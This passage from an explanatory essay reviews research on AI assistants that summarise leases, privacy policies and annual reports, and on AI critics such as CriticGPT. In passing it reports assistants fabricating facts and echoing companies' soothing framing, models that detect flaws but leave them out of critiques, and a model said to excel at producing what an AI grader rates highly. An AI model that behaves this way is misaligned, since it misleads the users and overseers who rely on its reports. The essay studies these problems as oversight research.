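Like many of GPT-3's mistakes in Kolt's test, the Netflix error and the missing right to complain understate the customer's rights. A customer in a country whose law requires refunds might never ask for one. Even a faithful summary can have this effect, because contracts sometimes contain terms that no court would enforce. In the 2022 article, Arbel and Becher warned that people might obey such terms if their assistant did not identify them as unenforceable. Identifying them requires knowledge of the law as well as the contract.

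Arbel and Becher also listed 11 traps for unwary consumers in Spotify's terms and checked whether simplified versions from ChatGPT and Claude mentioned them. Both versions covered most of the traps but left out different ones, so using two assistants might catch more than using one. Simplifying technical terms also caused problems. One version replaced the legal term "consequential damages" with "follow-on damages", which has no established legal meaning.

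None of these errors would show up in a readability score. The Flesch–Kincaid grade level, one of the measures in the study, is

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

"You can always get a refund" and "You can never get a refund" have the same number of words and syllables, so they get the same readability grade. A model can make a contract more readable by this measure while reversing its meaning.

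### What later tests found

*Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (2025) found further problems in the answers of a privacy assistant built on GPT-4o. Five answers contained fabrications, including a claim that PayPal undergoes external audits of its anonymisation practices, which its policy did not specify. Twelve repeated the policies' soothing marketing language, and so kept the companies' framing even where the facts were right. Their reassuring conclusions irritated some participants.

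Another 13 answers were incomplete because the software had downloaded only part of four policies. The assistant told one user that there were "no clear details about the security measures". A sceptical user would hold that against the company, although the missing details could have been in the part that the assistant never received. If an assistant can't tell whether details are missing from the document or only from its own copy, it will make sceptical users distrust honest senders.

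*Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* (2025) also warns that language models can misread privacy policies in subtle but significant ways. Better models will presumably misread them less often, but they will not fix a faulty download, and more fluent writing could make reassurances repeated from the policy more persuasive.

Evidence on rental disputes is thinner. *Logical Lease Litigation* (2025) describes LogicLease, which uses a language model to extract the facts of a dispute and a separate program to apply New York rental law to them. This separation is useful because a person can inspect the legal rules. LogicLease reached the right answer in all ten test cases, but its developers had invented some of the cases and shortened the documents to save money. Ten cases also can't establish much, because a system that was wrong a quarter of the time would still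 get all ten right about once in every 18 tests.

### Whether people choose better

A summary can be readable and accurate without improving anyone's decision. GPT-4's version of the Amazon clause is easy to read and correctly says that the buyer owns the goods once the carrier has them. But a buyer who doesn't realise this means she bears the cost of a lost parcel won't think to insure it. Researchers have to look at what people do with an assistant to find out whether it improves their decisions.

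In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of explanations separately from their quality. They did not test an AI assistant, but asked 293 parents to decide whether their child could use a learning app. Each parent saw the same privacy policy in one of six formats. One was plain text. Others highlighted important terms, added plain-language explanations, split the policy into sections with a minimum time on each page, or followed it with a slide show of the key points. The parents then took a six-question quiz, and the researchers counted five correct answers as adequate understanding.

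The slide show did best, but only 41.7 percent of the parents who saw it passed the quiz on their first attempt. Neither it nor the runner-up, the sectioned policy with highlighting, did significantly better than plain text after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Among parents who failed, reviewed the material and retook the quiz, 66.4 percent improved their score. In the formats that let parents consent whatever their score, 97.3 percent of those who failed consented anyway.

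This is discouraging for assistants, because most parents did not understand the policy well even with explanations available. But every parent also had to scroll through the full text, so the experiment tested explanations added to a long document. An assistant that replaced 120 clauses with ten lines might do better. The consent figure also doesn't show that parents chose badly. Some might have agreed to the same terms with perfect understanding, especially since the decision was hypothetical.

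The virtual-reality study comes closer to real choices. Freiberger and colleagues had 21 people pick apps from a store, first without the assistant and then with it, both as a chat and as a talking avatar. Participants asked an average of nine follow-up questions, and several said they had become more aware of what apps collect. They still chose mainly on price, usefulness and looks. Privacy mostly mattered as a reason to reject an app, with some participants ruling out any that had poor ratings.

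A veto can be a sensible way to use a summary, since the user only has to notice the worst problems. It also makes the rating decisive. If GPT-4o gave a harmless app a red light, a user might reject it without reading the explanation, and a green light on a harmful app would remove the user's only safeguard. The study was small and exploratory, most of its participants were students, and it did not establish which app was best for each of them.

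A direct test of decision quality would need a known right answer. Researchers could, for example, ask participants to choose among several contracts and pay them according to the terms of the one they chose. They could then compare participants given the full contracts, an assistant, or an accurate list of every relevant term. The difference in earnings between the last two groups would measure how much money the assistant's mistakes cost participants. None of the studies above did this, so their evidence that assistants make contracts shorter and easier to read is much stronger than their evidence that people end up with better contracts.

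### The duty to read

Assistants could also change which terms courts enforce. The *duty to read*, a doctrine of American contract law, binds people to a contract's written terms whether or not they have read them. Benoliel and Becher (2019), in *The Duty to Read the Unreadable*, explain that courts routinely apply the doctrine to consumers, and object that it burdens only one side. Barnes, in *Form Contract Consent and the Doctrinal Ordinariness of Limited Awareness*, defends the courts and rejects the common view that people do not really consent to contracts they have not read.

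Much consumer protection law softens this duty to read, for example by banning certain terms or allowing judges to strike them down. A common justification is that nobody can be expected to read so much fine print. In a review for Jotwell, the law professor Stacy-Ann Elvy summarises Arbel and Becher's view that smart readers may soon make this justification obsolete. If a free assistant can explain any contract in a minute, a consumer who ignores it has arguably chosen not to know. Enforcing the terms would also let companies offer a lower price to people who knowingly accept a harsher contract.

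Assistants might even protect people who don't use them. Suppose 100 tenants are each considering a different lease, 30 of the leases contain a harmful clause, and 60 of the tenants use an assistant that catches 90% of such clauses. The tenants using the assistant would refuse about 16 of the 30 harmful leases. A landlord who loses more than half of his applicants this way has good reason to drop the clause for everyone. Arbel and Becher similarly argue that an informed minority of consumers could be enough to make companies compete on the contract terms they offer.

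In the same example, weakening protection too early could harm tenants. Until landlords change their leases, 14 tenants still sign harmful ones. If courts refuse to enforce the clause, none of them has to pay. If courts enforce it because the tenants could have had the lease read, all 14 have to pay, including 12 who never used an assistant. Landlords might also work out which tenants use assistants and offer the better lease only to them, which would remove the benefit to everyone else. Arbel and Becher raise this risk and urge policymakers not to expand the duty to read prematurely.

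In *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, Hoffman predicts that courts will start to treat AI assistance as normal when they ask what a reasonable consumer would have understood. That would penalise people without an assistant, who would tend to be those already at a disadvantage. Hoffman thinks cheap access would not solve this, because people also need to know which AI to trust.

Under the duty to read, a customer is still bound by a contract term that her assistant leaves out, and Arbel and Becher note that she currently has little recourse against the assistant's developer. Courts could give weight to what the assistant told her, but an error like "follow-on damages" might then change the meaning of the contract. Companies can also write terms that mislead the software, which gives courts another reason not to assume that a consumer with an assistant was well informed.

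Some objections would apply even to perfect assistants. Reading a contract helps little if every competitor uses the same terms. *The Duty to Make Contracts Understandable* (2025) accepts that consumers can't negotiate and often face identical unfair terms, but argues that there is no proper contract unless they have had an opportunity to understand it. *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy* agrees with the legal scholars Robin Kar and Xiaowei Yu that most privacy policies are "pseudo-contract", which courts should not treat as binding. On that view, making the policies easier to read doesn't oblige people to read them.

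Researchers also disagree about whether companies should keep writing for people. *No More Trade-Offs. GPT and Fully Informative Privacy Policies* (2024) cites evidence that simplified policies barely improve consumers' understanding, and points out that many policies are too vague to explain who gets which data and why. It proposes much fuller policies, which a language model would then condense. Assistants would have more information to work with, but people without one would face an even longer document. *Read But Not Understood?* (Schwarcz, Cude and colleagues, 2026), a study of homeowners' insurance, argues that clear wording is valuable even if few customers read it, because it helps regulators spot unfair terms and makes it harder for companies to choose a convenient interpretation in a dispute.

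## Whether facts an assistant finds affect its advice

An assistant can find a harmful clause in a lease, quote it correctly when asked, and still recommend signing because the clause did not affect its advice. A tenant who follows that advice is no better protected than if the assistant had missed the clause. The best evidence on this problem comes from company filings, which are long, describe risks with definite amounts, and inform a decision that researchers can easily record, such as whether to buy or sell the company's shares.

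### Awareness, acquisition and integration

The *processing cost* of a disclosure is the time and effort it takes to use it. *Disclosure Processing Costs, Investors' Information Choice, and Equity Market Outcomes* (Blankespoor, deHaan and Marinovic, 2019) divides this cost into three parts. *Awareness* means knowing that a disclosure exists. An investor may not realise, for example, that annual reports can describe events after the end of the financial year. *Acquisition* means getting the report and extracting the fact, such as a figure in a footnote. *Integration* means working out what the fact implies for the decision, such as how much less the shares are worth if a lender can demand early repayment.

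Making disclosures more available lowers the first two costs but, as Blankespoor and colleagues point out, does little to lower the third, integration. Integration also has no natural end, because more analysis can always make an estimate more accurate. They acknowledge that the boundaries between the three costs are blurry.

Du and Tang improved models' answers by supplying the right passage, which mostly made the facts easier for the models to acquire. A model could answer nearly all of their questions correctly and still give poor investment advice.

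### Summaries and share prices

One well-known result seemed to show that models could help with integration too. In *Bloated Disclosures*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, summarise managers' discussions of results in annual reports and transcripts of calls with analysts, all from 2009 to 2020. The summaries were about 25 and 30 percent as long as the originals, respectively. The researchers measured tone by counting positive and negative words, and reported that the summaries' tone explained share-price reactions better than the originals' tone did. They called the removed text "bloat".

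The paper's authors withdrew it in October 2025, after one of them tried to replicate key results and the replication did not support the reported findings. The result is therefore not evidence that summaries help investors. Even if it had held up, it would have shown only that a summary's tone matched the market's reaction, not that its readers made better decisions.

Newer evidence shows that models can extract information that matters to investors. Koijen and Levy (2026), in *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, studied how well AI systems explain price movements. According to Chicago Booth's *How AI Is Helping to Explain Stock-Price Moves*, they tested three leading models live on nearly 2,000 earnings announcements in late 2025. The best models explained about 17 percent of the variation in same-day share prices, while the standard measure, the gap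 between earnings and analysts' forecasts, explains about 5 percent. But a good average across many announcements doesn't show whether a model would respond to one important paragraph in a long document.

### One paragraph in a growing filing

Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, a preliminary draft, tested exactly that. For each of 12 American companies, they wrote a paragraph about a specific risk, such as a lawsuit settlement or a loan condition that the company was close to breaching. They put it in a condensed version of the company's annual report and measured how likely a model was to recommend selling rather than buying or holding. Then they replaced the paragraph with neutral text of the same length, using five different replacements. The influence of the risk paragraph in a document of length ℓ is

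*U*(ℓ) = *D*(*T*, ℓ) − ⅕ [*D*(*N*₁, ℓ) + … + *D*(*N*₅, ℓ)],

where *D* is the probability of "sell", *T* is the version with the risk paragraph, and *N*₁ to *N*₅ are the neutral versions.

They lengthened the document from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens, or roughly from 1,500 to 96,000 words, by adding accounting and legal text unrelated to the company. A complete annual report might contain good reasons to worry less about the risk, but unrelated text should not change a rational reader's response.

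Inserting any paragraph shifts a model's answer slightly, so Liu and Liu also inserted ten irrelevant paragraphs and checked whether the risk paragraph had a larger effect. Their main model was a mid-sized version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The table gives the risk paragraph's influence in percentage points when the unrelated text came first. For Qwen3.8-max, a stronger commercial model, the judgement was the probability that the company would default within a year.

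| Model | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters (main model) | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | 10.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 4, 12 billion parameters | 4.7 | 1.8 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-max (default probability) | 6.1 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

When the unrelated text came after the company's report instead, the main model still responded measurably to the risk paragraph at 8,000 tokens. At 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the risk paragraph had no more effect than an irrelevant one in either arrangement. Yet when the researchers asked directly about the risk in a separate query, the model gave the right facts for all 12 companies at every length, and it never reported the risk when the paragraph was absent.

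At 80 words a clause, a 120-clause lease would come to about 13,000 tokens, which is within the range where this model stopped responding.

The researchers also wrote seven versions of each risk, from nearly harmless to nearly ruinous. In the short document, the sell probability rose by 23 points from the mildest version to the most severe. At 128,000 tokens, it rose by only 4 points. The model still put 79 percent of pairs in the right order, down from 93 percent in the short document. An adviser like this would recognise that one risk is worse than another but treat both as almost irrelevant.

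### Why the model can still quote the fact

Liu and Liu looked inside the main model to find where the information gets lost. The model carries earlier text forward to its answer in two ways. *Attention* lets it use any earlier word directly. It also keeps a fixed-size running summary, which it updates as it reads.

The researchers had the model read the version with the risk paragraph but replaced its running summary with one from a neutral version. This removed about two-thirds of the paragraph's influence, even though attention could still reach the text. When they instead put the summary from the risk version into the neutral one, nearly half of the influence appeared, although that document didn't contain the paragraph. Blocking attention to the paragraph removed 44 to 48 percent of its influence. These shares overlap because the running summary and attention affect each other.

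A likely explanation is that a fixed-size summary holds less about each fact as the document grows, while a direct question focuses attention on the relevant part. Liu and Liu have not tested this dilution directly. It can't be the whole explanation, because Llama has no running summary of this kind and its response faded too.

### Stronger models and real filings

Stronger models lost less of their response in longer documents. The 27-billion-parameter model responded measurably at every length, and the risk paragraph affected it about as much at 128,000 tokens as it affected the main model at 2,000. The evidence of a problem in Qwen3.8-max is fairly weak. Its response fell by about half, to a level the researchers could not distinguish from the effect of an irrelevant paragraph, but the fall could be due to chance. The model also kept 88 percent of its response to the severity of a risk.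 The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may use a fact reliably in much longer documents.

Factors other than capability also matter. The main model was a *base model*, which is trained to predict text but not trained further as an assistant. The researchers chose it because the tools they needed to inspect its internals exist only for base models. The further-trained version of the same size was the best of the Qwen3.5 models at responding to severity, but it behaved strangely in long documents, which Liu and Liu can't explain. The risk paragraph made it less likely to recommend selling when the unrelated text came first, and more likely when that text came last.

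The next experiment used 20 real annual reports, all filed after the models' training ended. In each report, the researchers replaced one company-written disclosure and deleted any other passage that repeated its figures. In excerpts of about 2,000 tokens, the real disclosure raised the 27-billion-parameter model's sell probability by an average of 3.7 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. For the 16 disclosures that were clearly bad news, the increase was 4.2 points and statistically significant. In the complete reports, the average effect was zero, although the model answered questions about the disclosure correctly for all 20.

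This test is more realistic but harder to interpret, because a complete report contains other information about the company that might reasonably lead a careful analyst to give one paragraph less weight. Similar text may also interfere. When the researchers surrounded the risk paragraph with other companies' risk disclosures instead of unrelated text, Qwen3.8-max responded less at 2,000 tokens and in the wrong direction at 8,000. The main model didn't respond to the real disclosures even in short excerpts, so the finding depends on one model. Liu and Liu call it exploratory.

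### What restored the effect

Letting a model think for longer may not make it use a fact it can state. When Liu and Liu tested this with Qwen3.8-max, extended reasoning did not restore the disclosure's influence at 128,000 tokens, and at 2,000 tokens it reduced that influence from 5.5 points to between 0.7 and 1.9.

They tested three other remedies on the main model, with these effects on its sell probability in percentage points:

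| Procedure | 2,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Read the document and decide | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Take notes on each part, then decide from the notes alone | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Repeat the risk paragraph word for word before the decision | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Answer a question about the risk, then decide with the answer and the document in view | 12.6 | 8.5 |

Taking notes failed even when the whole document fitted into one part. The researchers read the notes and found the risk missing from all 24 sets for the short documents and from 21 of 24 for the long ones. The model had filled its limited space with revenue, expenses and cash. These notes fall far short of a decision-sufficient summary, because they leave out the one fact that should have changed the decision. Longer notes or better instructions might work, but the experiment tested only this fairly basic version of a common design.

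The targeted question worked for all 12 companies at 128,000 tokens. A short statement of the facts written by the researchers worked as well as an answer written by the model. The word-for-word copy had little effect in the same position, so position alone was not enough. The five kinds of inserted text differed in wording, structure and accuracy all at once, so the researchers can't tell which of these matters most. When they added the risk paragraph to the 12 companies' complete annual reports, the targeted question raised the sell probability by 4.3 points, while reading the report directly had almost no effect.

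This remedy requires someone to know about the risk already, because the question named it. An assistant for tenants could work through a checklist that includes structural repairs, but that wouldn't help with a harmful clause on a topic missing from the list. The remedy could also make a model overreact. In the short document, it raised the effect from 3.2 to 12.6 points without adding any information, and the experiment doesn't establish which figure is right.

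### Testing an assistant by its advice

Asking an assistant to quote the clause on structural repairs shows that it can find the clause when the user names it. The main model would have passed this test for all 12 companies while giving advice that took no account of the risk. The test can even hide the problem, because a tenant who asks about repairs and then asks in the same conversation whether to sign has more or less applied the remedy. The advice may then reflect the repair clause but still overlook a clause she never asked about.

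Liu and Liu recommend checking whether the judgement changes appropriately when the information changes in a meaningful way. A tester could submit the lease in separate conversations, once as written and once with the repair clause replaced by a harmless one, and ask each time how risky it would be to sign. Trying several harmless replacements would show how much the answer varies even without a meaningful change, and a more expensive repair clause should produce a stronger warning.

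Asking an assistant for a risk estimate is better than asking for a yes or no. If an assistant answering yes or no advised against signing 30 percent of the time without the clause and 33 percent with it, a tester would need several thousand runs of each version to detect the difference reliably. Doing that many runs is more realistic for a developer or a consumer organisation than for a tenant.

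It is also worth testing whether irrelevant information changes an assistant's advice. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026), models chose between a safe and a risky asset after seeing images unrelated to the payoffs. Positive images made them 16.8 percentage points more likely to choose the risky asset, but hardly changed their stated probability that it was good. Those probabilities were close to correct, so checking them alone would have missed the images' effect on the choices.

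An assistant that overreacted to every unusual clause would score highly on influence, so a high score doesn't mean the advice is good. *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation* (2025) measures results instead. It has people and AI models trade after reading only a market report, then judges the report by how well the trades did. That is closer to what a reader cares about, but luck has a large effect on trading results. A test of influence avoids this problem, though the tester has to know roughly how much the advice should change.

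### Investors who overrate their own ability

The person who receives good advice also has to understand it and know how much of the work the assistant did. In *Interactivity and Illusions of Ability*, Croom (2025) gave 264 accounting students earnings reports from two fictional companies and five minutes to answer five questions about each. One group could question an AI chatbot, another saw the same AI answers on a static page, and a third had no AI help. The students then rated how well they could analyse another company's report without assistance, on a scale from 1 to 11, and took a ten-question quiz on what they had read.

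| Group | Rating of own ability | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 6.69 | 6.05 |
| Static page | 6.22 | 6.65 |
| No AI | 6.11 | 4.62 |

Students learned more about the companies with either form of AI help. But students who used the chatbot learned less, and thought more highly of their own ability, than students who read the same answers on a page. Croom argues that a conversation makes people feel in control of the tool's output, so they credit themselves with some of the tool's skill. They may also remember how they got an answer better than they remember the answer itself.

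The effect on confidence is small, and the evidence for it is moderate. A second experiment, with 120 students who all typed their own questions, found a similar difference of about half a point between a more and a less conversational tool. That difference was of borderline statistical significance. In a third experiment, with 389 people with investing experience, the chatbot raised self-ratings somewhat for complex questions but not for simple ones. It also made people who worked on complex questions more comfortable judging the investment.

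Croom expected the chatbot to raise people's willingness to invest by a larger amount after complex questions than after simple ones, but found no such difference overall. Using a statistical model, Croom did find an indirect effect, in which the chatbot made people more comfortable and those who felt more comfortable were more willing to invest. This evidence is weaker because the experiment did not randomly assign how comfortable people felt. Croom suggests that source references in the chatbot's answers could help investors separate its abilities from their own, but none of the three experiments tested this.

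## Assistants trained to find flaws

In Liu and Liu's experiment, a targeted question made a model take account of a risk, but someone had to know which risk to ask about. A *critic* is a model trained to point out flaws in a text, an answer or a piece of code, so it could raise problems the listener has not thought of. Given a lease, it might report that clause 12 makes the landlord responsible for the building, while clause 87 makes the tenant pay for structural repairs. The tenant can then check the problem by reading two clauses instead of 120.

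### Why checking can be easier than producing

Finding a bug in a program can take days, but confirming one that someone else has found may take a minute. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) includes some tests built around this difference. In one, a model had to label each statement in a set true or false so that every condition on a list held. Finding a solution can require a long search, but a critic can show that a proposed solution is wrong by naming one condition it breaks, which a person can check in seconds.

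When a critic names a specific flaw, the listener can check it herself without having to trust the critic. But if the critic reports no flaws, she would have to repeat the whole search to know whether it missed any. Critics are therefore better at giving her reasons to reject a disclosure than reasons to accept one.

Some flaws are also hard to check. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a question about how to solve climate change. Checking an answer might raise complex economic questions, which might depend on predictions about the effects of climate change.

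### Flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained language models to imitate critiques written by people. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a short passage. In one example, a summary of a story's setting describes a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the kingdom is in a video game.

They then asked paid reviewers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some reviewers worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques from the model. The summaries came from the model, from people doing their best, and from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. Reviewers with the critiques found about 50 percent more flaws. They found the hidden flaws 45 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for reviewers working alone.

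To check whether reviewers were simply accepting whatever the model suggested, the researchers asked the people who wrote the misleading summaries to judge the criticisms. These writers considered 71 percent valid when reviewers had help and 73 percent when they did not, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the others.

Even with help, reviewers missed more than half of the hidden flaws. The task was fairly easy, taking people ten minutes at most, so the results are limited evidence about documents that people struggle to evaluate at all.

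In this study, critics kept up as senders improved. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster. This is encouraging for a listener whose critic is as capable as the sender, but less so for a tenant whose free assistant is much weaker than the landlord's software. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think the trend was general.

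### Flaws a model detects but does not report

A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to explain what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues measured this by comparing the quality of the answers that three procedures produce:

| Measure | Procedure |
|---|---|
| *G* (generate) | The model writes one answer |
| *D* (discriminate) | The model writes two answers and keeps the one it rates as less likely to contain a flaw |
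| *C* (critique) | The model writes two answers and criticises both, and the one with the less serious criticism wins, with people judging how valid and serious each criticism is |

If *D* is higher than *G*, the model can recognise some of its own bad answers. If *D* is also higher than *C*, its ratings contain information about quality that is missing from its critiques, and *D* − *C* measures this gap.

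The gap was positive for summaries and logic puzzles, and negative for addition and reading-comprehension questions. For summaries, it was about as large in big models as in small ones, so making the models more capable did not narrow it.

With a gap like this, a critic can report no flaws in a document that the same model would rate as probably flawed. Liu and Liu found the reverse, where a model could state a fact that did not affect its judgement. An assistant could partly address the gap by showing its rating next to its list of flaws. A tenant who reads "no specific problem found, but probably flawed" can't verify the rating, but she has a reason to get a second opinion.

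The gap is only a rough measure of unreported flaws. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognise the writing style of someone who often makes mistakes, and mark the answer down without detecting any particular error. The procedure behind *C* also has a small advantage, because the model can offer uncertain criticisms and leave people to discard the bad ones.

### CriticGPT

Two years later, OpenAI researchers trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that critiques computer code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs, a second model called a *reward model* learns to predict the ratings, and further training makes the first model more likely to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

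People who can't find the bugs themselves are poor judges of which critique is best. McAleese and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by planting bugs. Contractors took code written by ChatGPT, inserted a subtle bug and described it as if they had caught it in a review. They were supposed to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, knowing what a good critique should contain. They recorded whether each critique caught the planted bug, whether it left out serious problems, and whether it included invented bugs or trivial complaints. They also gave each critique an overall rating, which the reward model learned to predict.

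Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because raters agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to compare them with.

CriticGPT also searches through possible critiques before giving one. The software forces it to quote a piece of the code and comment on it, samples four versions, keeps the two with the highest reward, and extends each of those in the same way. After four rounds it has 28 candidates. It chooses the one with the highest value of

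reward + *λ* × (number of passages flagged),

where *λ* is a number the developer sets. A higher *λ* favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones. The developer can change it without retraining the critic.

Raters preferred the model's critiques to those of human contractors in 63 percent of cases on code with naturally occurring errors, and in more than 80 percent on code with planted bugs. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique, but they made fewer comments than the model and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved. The 63 percent figure is more relevant, but a person had already noticed each of the natural errors, so it doesn't show how well the model finds bugs that everyone has missed.

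CriticGPT invented bugs more often than people did. When contractors edited its critiques, the teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer. The contractors often deleted its comments and less often added their own. But this editing takes expertise. The contractors could run the code to see whether a bug was real, while a tenant may have no comparable way to test a claim about housing law.

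The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. In 24 percent of the cases where it reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters working without critiques marked down only 6 percent of the "flawless" answers that much. The critic therefore found many errors that people had missed, but most of its reports did not reveal a problem that serious.

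### When extra flags cost more than they save

*Precision* is the share of a critic's flags that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real flaws that the critic flags. Raising *λ* in CriticGPT's search increases recall but lowers precision.

Suppose a lease contains five harmful clauses, and the tenant can choose between three settings of a critic. Checking each flag takes $5 worth of her time, and each harmful clause she catches saves her $60.

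| Setting | Flags | Correct flags | Precision | Recall | Savings minus checking costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5 | 3 | 60% | 60% | $155 |
| Medium | 10 | 4 | 40% | 80% | $190 |
| Broad | 30 | 5 | 17% | 100% | $150 |

Going from the cautious setting to the medium one adds five flags, which cost $25 to check and save $60. Going from medium to broad adds 20 flags, which cost $100 to check and save another $60. The broad setting finds every harmful clause but leaves her $5 worse off than the cautious one.

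Extra flags are worth having if the share that are correct exceeds the cost of checking one flag divided by the saving from one real flaw. Here that threshold is 5/60, or about 8 percent. Only 5 percent of the flags added by the broad setting are correct, so they are not worth having. The setting's overall precision is 17 percent, which is above the threshold, so a developer who looked only at that figure would wrongly choose the broad setting. If each harmful clause cost the tenant $1,000, the threshold would be 0.5 percent and the broad setting would be best.

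This assumes that she checks every flag. If she stops after 12 and the flags are in random order, she would find two harmful clauses on average with the broad setting, fewer than the three she would find with the cautious one. Putting the most reliable flags first helps, and Saunders and colleagues did this by ranking critiques on the model's own estimate of their helpfulness.

False flags waste time and can also cause mistakes. McAleese and colleagues warn that an invented bug could lead a reviewer into an error she would otherwise have avoided. Similarly, a tenant might turn down a good lease because her assistant flagged a harmless clause.

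### Critics in 2025 and 2026

Later work has trained critics on tasks where their verdicts can be checked. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a single model solves mathematics problems and criticises each step as it goes. Rewarding it for accurate critiques raised the share of wrong steps it caught from 31.6 to 57.3 percent. Another AI model labelled the steps as right or wrong, so the figures are approximate, but the trained model clearly still missed many errors.

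Developers can also train a small critic for one type of flaw. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) describes a critic with four billion parameters that checks answers for misquoted table data. A larger model labelled about 7,700 examples, and the critic learned first by imitation and then from rewards for correct verdicts. Using a model to label examples is much cheaper than paying contractors to plant bugs, but the critic may also learn the larger model's mistakes.

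General-purpose models now review code without special training as critics. Theo Browne, an early tester of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, called it an excellent reviewer that finds problems other models miss, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026). One person's impression is weak evidence, but Browne also called the model OpenAI's worst release ever, so had no obvious wish to flatter it.

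Critics do less well when they have to predict whether an idea will work. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) trained critics to judge machine learning proposals before anyone runs them, using the results of earlier proposals as the right answers. The best critic was right 66.7 percent of the time, up from 49.9 percent before training. Google's much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, without special training, was right 54.3 percent of the time.

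Models do much better when they can try an idea and see the result. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of machine-learning experiments, and a separate AI agent wrote the code and reported the outcomes. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, beat the expert baseline, the best human attempt at each task. Sherburn estimates that it used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently, with a wide 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

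### Judgements without a clear answer

Many disclosures call for a judgement that no experiment can settle in time. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research, where it may take years to learn which ideas were good, if anyone ever does. For each pair of proposals, the model had to pick the one that an experienced researcher preferred.

An AI model wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher felt strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart.

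The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels 60 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would agree 77 percent of the time, based on comparing the labels with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who set the label. The other models all scored close enough to 50 percent that their results could be due to chance.

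Fable 5 did better when it reasoned for longer, scoring 48 percent at the lowest effort and 60 percent at the highest. But the presentation of the proposals also affected the models' choices. Swapping the order of two proposals moved a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. A sender could exploit both tendencies without writing anything false.

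Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a similar contrast in GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that Browne praised as a code reviewer. He thinks it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. If he is right, a developer who trained such a model as a critic, with another AI grading its critiques, might get critiques that the grader rates highly but that don't help the listener.

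With only 92 pairs, each of these scores is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the test can't reliably rank the models. The labels are also opinions, and researchers agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time before the discussions and the filtering. One commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models also had too few resources to form a considered view.

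TASTE also tests a model's overall preference between proposals rather than its ability to find flaws. A model that scores at chance might still notice that a proposed experiment has no control group, but its score suggests that it would be unreliable at judging how much that matters compared with the other proposal's weaknesses. A listener can usually confirm that a control group is missing, but has no similarly quick way to check the model's judgment of how serious the omission is.

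### True statements that mislead by selection

A critic that checks each statement for errors will find nothing wrong with a message that misleads only by omission. For example, if a prosecutor runs twenty forensic tests and shows the judge only one match, a critic could confirm that the test is recognised and the match is real. But the right verdict depends on how many tests he ran, which the message doesn't reveal.

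The critic built by Saunders and colleagues was good at finding omissions, and most of its critiques pointed out something that a summary had failed to cover. It could find these omissions by comparing the summary with the original passage, whereas a listener's critic often has only the sender's message.

The critic can still ask how many tests the prosecutor ran. The question is useful if he has to answer truthfully, but the critic would also ask it of an honest prosecutor who ran only one test. If one prosecutor in ten hides tests, a critic that raised the question about every report would have a recall of 100 percent and a precision of 10 percent. If prosecutors were free not to answer, the judge would again have to draw conclusions from their silence.

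A record from outside the message would help much more. If the laboratory published a log of every test, the critic could compare it with the prosecutor's report, and the judge could quickly confirm the discrepancy. Without such a record, someone who knows about the other tests has to disclose them, which is one reason to have a second AI argue the opposite side.

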